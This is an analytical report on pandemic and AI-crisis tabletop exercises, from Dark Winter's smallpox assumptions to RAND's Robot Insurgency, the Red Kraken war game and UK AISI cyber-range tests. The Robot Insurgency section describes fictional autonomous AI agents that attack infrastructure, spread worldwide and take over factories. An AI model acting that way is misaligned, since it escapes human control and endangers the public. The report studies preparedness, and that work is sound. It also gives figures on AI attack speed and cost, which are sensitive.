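The designers assumed that the attack infected 3,000 people and that each patient infected ten more. If N is the number of people infected in the attack and R is the average number whom each patient infects, the number of new cases after g generations of spread is:

N × R^g

The table compares a rate of ten with a rate of five.

| | Ten infections per patient | Five infections per patient |
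|---|---|---|
| Infected in the attack | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| First generation of spread | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Second generation | 300,000 | 75,000 |
| Third generation | 3,000,000 | 375,000 |

Halving the transmission rate cuts the number of third-generation cases to an eighth, because the reduction compounds with each generation. If a third of patients die, as the officials projected, the third generation would include about 125,000 deaths instead of 1 million.

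Six months after the exercise, two British researchers, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, estimated in *Nature* that each smallpox patient in a modern industrial country would infect four to six others, according to CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001). Five is the middle of that range. The rate among unvaccinated people had generally been between 3.5 and 6 over the previous three centuries.

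The designers based their higher figure on European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, and on the assumption that only about 20 per cent of Americans still had some immunity from childhood vaccination. They wrote that they had not intended their assumptions as definitive predictions. At the first meeting, however, a briefing slide gave the players an even higher figure, stating that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others.

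Gani and Leach thought that estimates of 10 to 20 came from atypical outbreaks. Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* describes two such outbreaks. In 1970 an engineer with smallpox entered a hospital in Meschede, Germany, and 19 other people fell ill, including one who had only walked briefly into the lobby. The engineer had a cough, which is very unusual in smallpox and spread the virus further. In Poland in 1963, the authorities took several weeks to recognise the disease, and by then 99 people besides the first patient had fallen ill.

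Gani and Leach accepted that a patient might infect 10 to 12 people for a short time, until doctors recognised the disease and hospitals introduced controls. This only partly supports the designers of Dark Winter, because doctors in the scenario recognised smallpox when officials knew of just 50 of the eventual 3,000 first victims. The players learned that patients become contagious only once the rash appears, so most of the other victims would have become contagious after the alarm. A shortage of isolation rooms in the scenario's hospitals might have kept transmission high for longer, but assuming ten new infections per patient for three generations is much harder to justify.

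A later analysis of European outbreaks from the same years, *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks*, suggests that control measures cut transmission by about 75 per cent. If the 3,000 victims did infect ten people each, but everyone after them infected only 2.5, the three generations would have 30,000, 75,000 and 187,500 cases. The last number is a sixteenth of the designers' figure.

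Some critics put the transmission rate lower still. J. Michael Lane, who had directed smallpox eradication at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told Scientific American that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, because they usually felt too ill to leave their beds by the time they were contagious. He called the assumption that nobody would isolate them effectively "totally unrealistic". The arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2006), gave a historical average of three. *Transmission Patterns of Smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War and found a median first-generation rate of two, with a range from 0 to 38.

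However, a median of two would be too low for planning against a large attack. If nine outbreaks each began with a patient who infected two people, and a tenth with a patient who infected 38, the median would be two but the mean would be 5.6. An attack on 3,000 people would probably include some patients like the tenth, so the mean is the better guide to the total number of people they would infect. Gani and Leach also thought estimates of around two ignored the immunity many people already had.

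It is also unclear how well any historical rate applies to another society. The medical anthropologist Ronald Barrett criticises Dark Winter for ignoring the social conditions behind a smallpox epidemic in Yugoslavia. The epidemic mainly affected marginalised Kosovan Albanians, whose relative lack of public health services made it harder to control. A high rate there may therefore reflect poor health services as much as the virus itself. However, *What was the primary mode of smallpox transmission?* points out that many modern buildings recirculate air, which could spread the virus further if it travels in fine droplets. The review treats the speed of spread in a developed country as unknown.

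A transmission rate of four to six that falls once doctors recognise the disease fits the evidence better than a constant ten. The worst case of 3 million is therefore probably at least eight times too high, even without any new vaccine.

But the vaccine shortage did not depend on the transmission rate. On 15 December, the vaccine was nearly gone and hospitals in the worst-affected states were overwhelmed, though every known case still came from the original attack. The people whom those patients had infected would not fall ill until about 20 December. A lower rate would have made the third meeting less desperate, but it would not have increased the vaccine supply. It might have changed the players' earlier choices, though, since they might have vaccinated differently if they had expected each patient to infect five people instead of 13.

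### What the players added, and what politicians did next

Dark Winter's designers took the size of the vaccine stockpile from real figures, so anyone could have calculated the shortage without the exercise by comparing 12 million doses with the population of the United States. The exercise could, however, show how experienced politicians behave when they have too little vaccine.

CIDRAP News reports that the players kept asking for information nobody had, such as where the attacks had taken place and how large the epidemic would become. Some wanted to quarantine whole areas without at first understanding what this would involve. Keating said that governors would not let Washington turn their states into "leper colonies". Because he was a serving governor, his remark is better evidence of a conflict between states and the federal government than the fictional governor's closed border, but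 it still comes from one group that played once.

A month later, Nunn described the exercise at a House of Representatives hearing and said that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, also referred to Dark Winter several times. The government later planned to offer vaccination to 10.5 million people in phases, a plan that Scientific American attributes partly to mock scenarios and mathematical models. Lane wanted to vaccinate only about 40,000 first responders before an attack, and the number of people actually vaccinated was closer to his figure.

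Dark Winter's effect on smallpox vaccine purchases is hard to judge. By March 2002 the government had ordered 209 million doses, many more than the players had in the exercise. But it had already ordered 40 million before the exercise, and in October 2001 somebody sent anthrax through the post. Officials might have bought the additional vaccine even without Dark Winter.

Scientific American also writes that the scenario "predicts" up to a million deaths, although its designers had said it was not a prediction. People can easily repeat a projected death toll without mentioning the assumptions behind it.

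### From smallpox to an AI-designed virus

Some questions recur across exercises. Whether to vaccinate families was on the agenda at the first Dark Winter meeting, and the exercise's designers reminded players that it had been a key issue in TOPOFF, an earlier American exercise. The question matters because a nurse may not come to work if her children are unprotected.

Atlantic Storm, held on 14 January 2005, simulated several governments instead of one. Players acted as presidents and prime ministers during smallpox attacks in several countries. A main question was whether governments with vaccine would share it with those without, and they were reluctant to do so, according to Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack*.

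Atlantic Storm's organisers used a much lower transmission rate than Dark Winter's. In Center for Biosecurity's *Assumptions* (2005), each victim of the attack infects three people, who each infect an average of 0.25 more, so the epidemic shrinks. If the attack had infected 3,000 people, as in Dark Winter, the next two generations would have had 9,000 and 2,250 cases. Two of Dark Winter's designers, Tara O'Toole and Randall Larsen, also helped create Atlantic Storm, so the change suggests they had come to think the earlier rate was too high, at least for an outbreak that authorities were trying to control.

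Atlantic Storm ended with a video of a possible outcome, which the organisers based on the decisions they expected the players to make. They acknowledged that the players might have chosen differently, so the toll in the video does not measure how well the players did.

Johns Hopkins held Event 201, a coronavirus exercise, shortly before COVID-19 appeared. The exercise assumed that each patient infected 1.7 others and that 10 per cent of patients died, according to Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model*. At that rate, three generations of spread multiply new cases by about five, compared with 1,000 in Dark Winter, so a large toll takes many more generations. Eric Toner, who directed the exercise, called the model "relatively crude" and said its errors became very large as play went on. He had intended it only to start a discussion.

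In WHO's Polaris II, national teams acted in their own emergency roles. An exercise like that can show whether an organisation knows its procedures, which a tabletop exercise with former ministers cannot.

AI became part of the scenario in February 2025, at a tabletop that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, held with the Munich Security Conference. O'Prey and Teran's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes an extremist group that uses AI to engineer a new virus. The virus causes more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths, a fatality rate of about 7 per cent. These figures are fictional, like Dark Winter's 3 million cases, so they are not evidence of how much harm AI could do.

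The attackers in these scenarios have needed less and less help. In Dark Winter, some players received an FBI memo saying there was "virtually zero" chance that a domestic group or individual had carried out the attack without a state's help. It said former Soviet scientists had very likely been involved. In Atlantic Storm, a terrorist group had obtained the virus from a former Soviet facility. Leitenberg called the exercise's assumptions about the group's abilities "grossly misleading". In the Munich scenario, AI supplies expertise that attackers in earlier scenarios needed a weapons scientist for. Harvard's Belfer Center goes further and imagines an attack by one person with minimal training.

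Much of the response to a biological attack, like the response to a cyberattack on hospitals, does not depend on who the attacker is. But an AI-designed virus could be new. The United States had 12 million doses of smallpox vaccine in Dark Winter, whereas nobody can stockpile a specific vaccine against a virus that does not exist yet.

Two problems appear in more than one of these exercises. Leaders lack information early on, and they disagree over who should get scarce vaccine or who has the authority to decide. Some of the same people designed Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm and made vaccine scarce in both, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. The lack of early information is a more convincing finding, because players in a much later series of exercises by different organisers also asked for help with it.

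### RAND's Viral Uplift exercises

That series is RAND's Viral Uplift. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject experts, or about 12 per exercise. Players in this format act as the senior members of the National Security Council and recommend what the government should do.

In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players have to manage the outbreak while trying to prevent deliberate attacks, and measures for one may interfere with the other. For example, a government that publishes everything it knows about the virus would help doctors but might also help an attacker.

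Players' recommendations depended on how they answered four questions:

- Does AI make existing biological threats somewhat worse, or does it change them fundamentally?
- Should governments restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them?
- At what point should a government escalate, and what would deter an attacker?
- How much scientific and commercial progress should it give up for security?

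Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted more intelligence and counterintelligence work, and a way to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities. Shenk and colleagues propose playbooks that would set out how to use these tools for each of the four questions.

Early warning is a sensible first choice because it would also help against a natural outbreak, so people can support it whatever they think of AI. That may partly explain why it came first. The scenario may also have played a part, since people who have just spent hours on a simulated pandemic are likely to want earlier notice of the next one. If the authorities in the scenario had caught the group before it released anything, participants might have ranked intelligence first.

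Running the exercise ten times is a clear improvement on Dark Winter because it can show whether a conclusion depends on who takes part. Ten is still a small sample, though. If a quarter of all similar groups would reject a proposal, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that all ten groups accepted it (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). All ten groups also worked from the same scenario, so repetition cannot show whether the scenario is realistic.

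RAND could learn more from another ten runs by varying what it tells players about AI. It could tell half the groups that AI gives attackers modest help, and the other half that AI gives them abilities they never had. If both halves recommended the same measures, a government could adopt them without waiting for experts to agree about AI. Any differences would show which decisions depend on the evidence about how much AI helps attackers.

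### How much AI helps an attacker

The evidence on AI-assisted attackers has changed since RAND (2024) had researchers play attackers planning a biological attack with help from AI models. The models gave some troubling answers, but these generally matched information already on the internet, and RAND concluded that the models did not substantially increase the risk. It also wanted future tests to be more sensitive, with more models, more researchers and less unwanted variation. An insensitive test can easily miss a modest effect, so the study was only limited evidence of safety for the models of its time, and it is even weaker evidence for the much more capable models of 2026.

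By contrast, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout pathogen engineering, and that separate biological design tools can design new proteins and predict the effects of genetic changes. It also cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger work.

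The two assessments could both be right, because the models improved a great deal between them. But the Atlantic Council is arguing for stronger biodefence, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger. The trials are better evidence than its general claims because a comparison group shows what people could have done without AI.

The evidence from a trial of AI assistance depends on the tasks its participants perform. Someone who writes a better plan with AI may still fail in a laboratory, just as an official who correctly describes an alert in a tabletop may be unable to send one. The most relevant trials would have novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, with and without AI, and record how many finish. Even a clear improvement with AI would not establish how likely an attack is. An attacker also needs materials, time, secrecy and a wish to kill people, and AI may help with some of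 these much less than with others.

A small improvement could still matter if many people tried. As an invented example, if 1,000 people attempted an attack and AI raised each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.1 to 1. A government would care about that change, but a trial with a few hundred participants could miss it, because most trials of that size would record no successes even at the higher rate.

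Most of these exercises start after the attack has succeeded, so they cannot show which estimate is right. A government can prepare for some of the consequences without knowing that. Participants in the RAND series wanted earlier warning. A health ministry could test part of its warning system by sending its laboratories an unlabelled sample of a harmless but unfamiliar virus and timing how long they took to report it.

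## Tabletop exercises about AI crises

Organisers of tabletop exercises about AI have had much less to work from than the designers of Dark Winter, who could look up how smallpox had spread in Europe. Most of the AI exercises took place before the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026, so organisers have had to invent the AI system, the attack and most of what the government knows about either. RAND's Viral Uplift was one such exercise, but most of the others are about cyberattacks.

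### CISA's two exercises and the playbook

In 2024 CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. They came from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. The participants discussed how they would share information and work together after an incident involving an AI-enabled system. AI was therefore the target of the attack, or at least part of what the attackers had broken into.

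CISA used the first exercise to help write the AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook. In the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators that use AI in their own work tested a draft of the playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The playbook came out in 2025.

This order was sensible. The first group had no plan to follow, so its hesitations could show what a plan needed to cover. The second group could then show where the draft was unclear. CISA also included AI developers, which many organisers of AI exercises do not.

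An outsider can't tell how well either group did, though. CISA's page on the series gives the objectives and the first scenario, but no ratings or list of changes made to the draft after the second exercise. CISA's announcement of the first exercise includes praise from many of the companies that took part, several of which sell security for AI systems.

### RAND's Day After method

RAND first used its "Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a later one in which senior officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through a crisis between the United States and Iran. RAND ran it six times in five months, revising it along the way.

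The AI version takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen people usually play the senior members of the National Security Council, as in Viral Uplift. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise like the present.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis, and they discuss possible responses that their imaginary staffs have drawn up. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. The players decide what to do next and look back at their earlier choices. Some groups also work out what the government could have done beforehand.

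Note-takers listen for issues that the decisions depend on, capabilities that the players want, and plans ("playbooks") that should already exist. They record what the discussion implies as well as what people say. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs.

The format is cheap enough to repeat with different people. But if 12 players have two hours, including two briefings, each can speak for less than ten minutes on average. The note-takers' categories also shape the results. Note-takers listen for missing capabilities and missing plans, and will nearly always hear some, but they have no category for what the government can already do well. A Day After report would therefore list gaps even if the government were fairly well prepared.

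### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they do not communicate with anyone.

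In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI agent | Work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

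The first and third responses are nearly impossible to combine, because a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking it for help. The players therefore wanted a way to identify attackers quickly.

The organisers withheld the attacker's identity and asked the players how to respond to the uncertainty, so the players were almost certain to wish for better attribution. Their search for measures they would not regret, whoever was responsible, is more informative. These measures included strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. A government could start on some of these without improving its ability to attribute attacks.

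The scenario also had the government considering whether to shut down digital systems, so it isn't surprising that all four groups discussed shutdowns. But the players did not know which systems to shut down first, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Having no better list, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors. They also noticed that many robots come from abroad, so the government would need help from foreign manufacturers. Some wanted physical off switches, since a compromised machine might ignore a command. A government can check for these gaps without another exercise by asking its officials for a shutdown order and the manufacturers' contact details.

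In the second turn, all four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society, but players in only one run pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the telephones and networks they would use to do it. Smith and colleagues write in their summary that "many participants" saw a need for secure communications, but their detailed findings trace the point to that one run. The note-takers may have missed a remark in the other three. If they did not, three groups made plans that depended on equipment they had good reason to distrust, though the script did not force them to.

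The players also disagreed about what ordinary people should do. Some thought the government might have to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. Neither of the two groups that discussed this settled it. This is useful to know because a real government would probably have the same disagreement, and could discuss it before a crisis.

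By contrast, it means little that many players thought an effective response to the AI agents might be nearly impossible. They based this on how far the agents had spread, which the organisers had decided.

### Who played

Smith and colleagues give the make-up of each group. "Officials" here includes former officials, and the analysts came from RAND and other research organisations.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
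|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| **Total** | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

The first three runs had 33 analysts and six officials in total, and the fourth had only officials. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. A junior analyst may be very good at noticing that a plan is missing, but her recommendations while playing the secretary of defence are weak evidence of what a real one would recommend.

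This matters less for the wishes for faster attribution, targeted shutdowns and a private channel to China, which came up in all four runs, including the one without analysts. It matters more for the worry about compromised telephones, which came up in one run. Smith and colleagues do not identify that run, so it is unclear whether officials or analysts thought of it.

The choice of players can also change what a group recommends. *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the scenario, China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have built AGI first and asks for government support. Players favoured a more aggressive response if they thought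 the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

All the players had received the same briefing, so much of the difference probably came from what they already believed. RAND recruited its Robot Insurgency players partly through their interest in AI and partly through recommendations from its own AI policy experts. These players may quickly accept that an AI agent could attack a country. A real cabinet might spend the first hour doubting it, and an exercise with volunteers who are interested in AI can't show how long that doubt would last.

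### Escalation in Cyber Surprise

In 2025, RAND also ran six sessions of a scenario called Cyber Surprise. In it, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that finds and repairs weaknesses in software. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks as the system makes these repairs. During the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications companies. Other attacks cripple systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon.

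Many players wanted to strike back hard, according to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it".

The organisers created the pressure to "use it or lose it" by writing a scenario in which access disappeared a little more each day. The players could still have accepted the loss, offered talks or waited for better evidence, so their willingness to escalate is a real finding about them, although nobody in an exercise has to live with the retaliation. RAND could learn how much the deadline mattered by running some sessions in which all access is already gone when the meeting starts. If those players also recommended sabotage, the deadline would be a poor explanation for the escalation.

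The players also complained that they had too little intelligence and could not tell who was behind the attacks. The organisers were largely responsible for this, because the evidence pointed to China but left open the possibility that an AI system had escaped its operators' control or that someone else was exploiting the confusion. Robot Insurgency had much the same suspects.

### FlowGPT in Germany, the Netherlands and France

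The players in three European exercises were all senior government policymakers. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report that 15 to 20 officials took part in each country. The officials played Cabinet members, so most were presumably acting above their real positions, but the exercises are still better evidence of how a government might reason than a discussion among analysts would be.

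In the first turn, criminals use a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that built it, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appears with few safeguards. Anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, so the government can no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

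Comparing the two turns shows which measures depend on a developer's cooperation. Restricting access to FlowGPT might slow the criminals in the first turn, but in the second they can switch to the open model. Protecting critical systems helps in both turns. An official may remember this better after spending the first turn on plans to restrain one company, though she could work it out without the exercise.

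The players had trouble deciding when a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks becomes a national crisis. They had no agreed threshold, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The organisers contributed to this delay by basing the scenario on a stream of crimes rather than a single disaster. But the delay also suggests that the players knew of no rule that settled the question.

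The American agencies also disagreed about severity in Cyber Storm IX, which supports this finding because that exercise had different organisers and involved an ordinary cloud attack. A threshold agreed in advance would probably save time in either case, but it could miss some serious attacks. For example, a rule that counts affected hospitals would not be triggered by attacks on a thousand small companies.

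The officials had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT's risks and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Shamir and colleagues conclude that governments need the technical capacity to evaluate AI independently. They also suggest using public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers. Both ideas are reasonable, but the exercise was designed to make the officials depend on the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute, which helped develop the exercise, evaluates AI models as its regular work. To find out how dependent a real government is, someone could ask its officials to assess an actual model within a week and see how much they can learn without the company's help.

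### Exercises for soldiers and members of Congress

The US Army instead runs AI tabletops to get AI tools into use faster. The first, in September 2025, brought together about 15 chief executives and led to a programme for adopting AI. The second brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for half a day on 27 April 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

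In the Army's scenario, an enemy used AI to attack its networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders could respond. The organisers then asked executives from companies that sell AI which existing AI tools could help. Given that scenario and those participants, the exercise was always likely to conclude that the Army needs more AI. That may be true, but the exercise did not establish it. The general in charge of Army Cyber Command did take away 19 points to work on, none of which was a specific product. The Army also intends to try promising tools within 30 to 90 days, and those trials could provide much better evidence than the discussion.

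On 21 July 2026, members of two House committees played a Taiwan war game in which an AI agent called Red Kraken played China's side. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that the organisers asked journalists to leave so that the players could speak freely. The public account of the game therefore comes mostly from CSIS.

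Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways. The other five involved the growing use of AI, and included cargo-routing software and prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that the American team spread its defences widely, while the agent concentrated first on West Coast ports and later on logistics software that the Americans had left undefended.

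The rules explain much of this. Suppose that each side has 20 tokens (an invented number) and the defenders put two on each of the ten targets. The attacker needs five tokens to win a target, so it can win four. Moving the defenders' tokens around can't prevent losses, because they would need 18 on a single target to be sure of holding it against all 20 of the attacker's. With equal budgets, the attacker can therefore always win something if it sees the defences first. The gaps that the members of Congress left are not evidence that they defended badly, although they may have.

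CSIS also considers the game a demonstration of how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing. The agent's attacks resembled those of Volt Typhoon, a real Chinese hacking group, as we would expect from an agent trained on past Chinese operations. A better test would be to leave some operations out of its training and see whether it could predict them. CSIS recommends that Congress pay for more games with AI agents and work with think tanks like itself, so it has an interest in the result.

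Politicians can also draw conclusions from a game that it did not test. In a committee press release carried by EIN Presswire, Michael McCaul, who led the members' participation, said after the game that Taiwan was "ill-prepared", both militarily and in cyber defence. He may be right, but the players were defending American transport networks, so his evidence must have come from elsewhere.

A simulation reported in October 2026 also dealt with Taiwan. Its organisers warned that Washington needs to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without starting open military conflict (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). A reader would need to know which attacks the organisers wrote into the scenario and how the players responded before treating such a warning as a finding.

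### Why agreement between the exercises counts for less than it seems

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says on its website that it has run hundreds of simulations. Rich Girven, one of its researchers, writes of "a growing body of evidence". Many of RAND's recommendations do agree. *Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players struggled to identify the attacker in games about Chinese efforts to exploit unrest over AI, and it recommends faster attribution and new playbooks. *Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* recommends that governments learn to evaluate AI without relying on developers. Hodgson, Horton and Malone's *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (2025) recommends more AI expertise in government, more resilient infrastructure and further war games.

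Some games probably appear in more than one report, so adding up the totals would probably exaggerate the evidence. The economic report and RAND's *Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* each cover 26 games, and both include games that used the same Business and Civil Society scenario in overlapping periods. RAND's *Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games, some of which may also be in the loss-of-control report, which includes a scenario on European energy.

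The games also use the same method and often the same note-taking categories, and some of the same people write the reports. Gregory Smith, for example, co-wrote the reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift. If the organisers tend to write scenarios in which the attacker is unknown, players will keep asking for better attribution, however many times RAND runs the games.

Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose that researchers average a result over n games, such as the share of players who want a certain capability, and that the results of any two games have a correlation of ρ. The average is then only as precise as one from this many independent games:

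n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nobody has measured ρ for these exercises. If it were 0.5, 26 games would provide about as much evidence as two independent ones, and even several hundred would provide no more than two would. If it were 0.2, 26 games would provide about as much evidence as four independent ones. At either value, a few games run by organisers who had never seen RAND's scenarios would add more evidence than another 20 from RAND.

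A finding is more persuasive when different kinds of exercise produce it. The European officials wanted developers to give governments more information, and companies in Cyber Storm IX wanted governments to share more with them. The organisers, players and scenarios were all different, so governments and companies probably do have trouble sharing what they know with each other.

### What a wish for a capability can show

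Players in Robot Insurgency wished for seven capabilities and five playbooks, from backup systems for banks and hospitals to a means of counterattacking a rogue AI agent. These wishes show that the players met obstacles they did not know how to get past. They don't show that the government lacks the capabilities, since an analyst or a former official may not know what a secret agency can do. They also don't show which item to buy first, because the players had no prices or budget and so no reason to leave anything out.

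It is also hard to know in advance how much a capability would help. Suppose that players in the first turn think there is a 70 per cent chance that China launched the attack and a 30 per cent chance that a rogue AI agent did. They get the attribution tool they wanted, which identifies either kind of attacker correctly 80 per cent of the time. It points to a rogue agent. The probability that a rogue agent is responsible is now:

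(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

There is still a 37 per cent chance that China did it, so the president would be asking for help from a country that may have just attacked the United States. To be 95 per cent sure that a rogue agent was responsible, the players would need a tool that was right about 98 per cent of the time. The exercise showed that players wanted faster attribution, but not how accurate it would have to be to change their minds.

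RAND could test whether the capabilities players asked for would make a difference by providing them in future exercises. Smith and colleagues suggest giving some future players a means of rapid attribution or a scenario with better-protected infrastructure, and having others criticise playbooks written in advance. Money for attribution tools might be better spent on backup telephones if groups with an imperfect tool argued just as long and chose the same responses as groups without one.

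## Putting fast, adaptive and unfamiliar AI threats into an exercise

In a two-turn tabletop such as RAND's Robot Insurgency, the attack advances only between discussions. This keeps the meeting orderly but removes the speed that would make an AI-driven attack so hard to handle. Organisers can restore much of that speed with a clock and simple arithmetic. Simulating an attacker that adapts to the defence is harder, and writing a scenario about a threat that nobody has met before is harder still.

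### What hourly injects hide

Suppose the invented health ministry holds another exercise, in which an attacker works through the country's 40 hospitals. The organisers give the players one inject an hour, each a report that another hospital has lost its records. The first arrives at 9:00 and the second at 10:00. At 10:05 the players order every hospital to disconnect from the shared network. The evaluators are impressed because the players have lost two hospitals and saved 38.

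The table shows what the same order would have achieved against faster attackers.

| Time between one hospital and the next | Hospitals lost by 10:05 | Hospitals saved |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2 | 38 |
| 10 minutes | 7 | 33 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 7 |
| 1 minute | 40 | 0 |

The players made the same decision at the same time in every row. To save 33 hospitals from the fastest attacker, the ministry would have to disconnect them before 9:07, and no minister can convene a meeting that quickly. The ministry therefore has to decide months earlier who may disconnect the hospitals without asking anybody. Hourly injects hide this need because they make the meeting appear to work.

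Organisers could keep the attack running while the players talk, and tell them afterwards what they had lost by the time of each decision. They could also recalculate the losses in old exercises if someone logged the time of each decision. The results would be slightly too pessimistic, since players who saw three hospitals lost in three minutes would probably have acted sooner.

### What pace a scenario can assume

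The one-minute attacker is invented, but scenario writers can find evidence about real AI systems in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has AI models attack simulated networks known as cyber ranges. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic model became the first to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates the attack would take people 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. By May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 completions in 10 attempts for a newer version of the model, which also completed a second range in 3 of 10 attempts.

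Both of those networks were undefended. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. An older model failed every time. A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of 12 successes in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

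Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times for these attacks of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, probably its fastest run. A scenario in which AI takes over a well-protected network in ten minutes is therefore much faster than these results support.

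But a 15.4-hour attack that began at six on a Friday evening would still finish before half past nine on Saturday morning, when few people might be watching. An attacker who controlled a network could then disable many of its systems at once. A realistic timeline might therefore have a long, quiet night followed by a few minutes in which many systems fail, and the players' best chance to intervene would come during the night.

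The tests give stronger support for attacks on many organisations at once. A successful GPT-6.2 Astra run had a median cost of $168, so 40 runs would cost about $6,700, and an attacker could start them all at the same time. This assumes that hospitals' networks are no harder to attack than AISI's simulated network, which seems plausible. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

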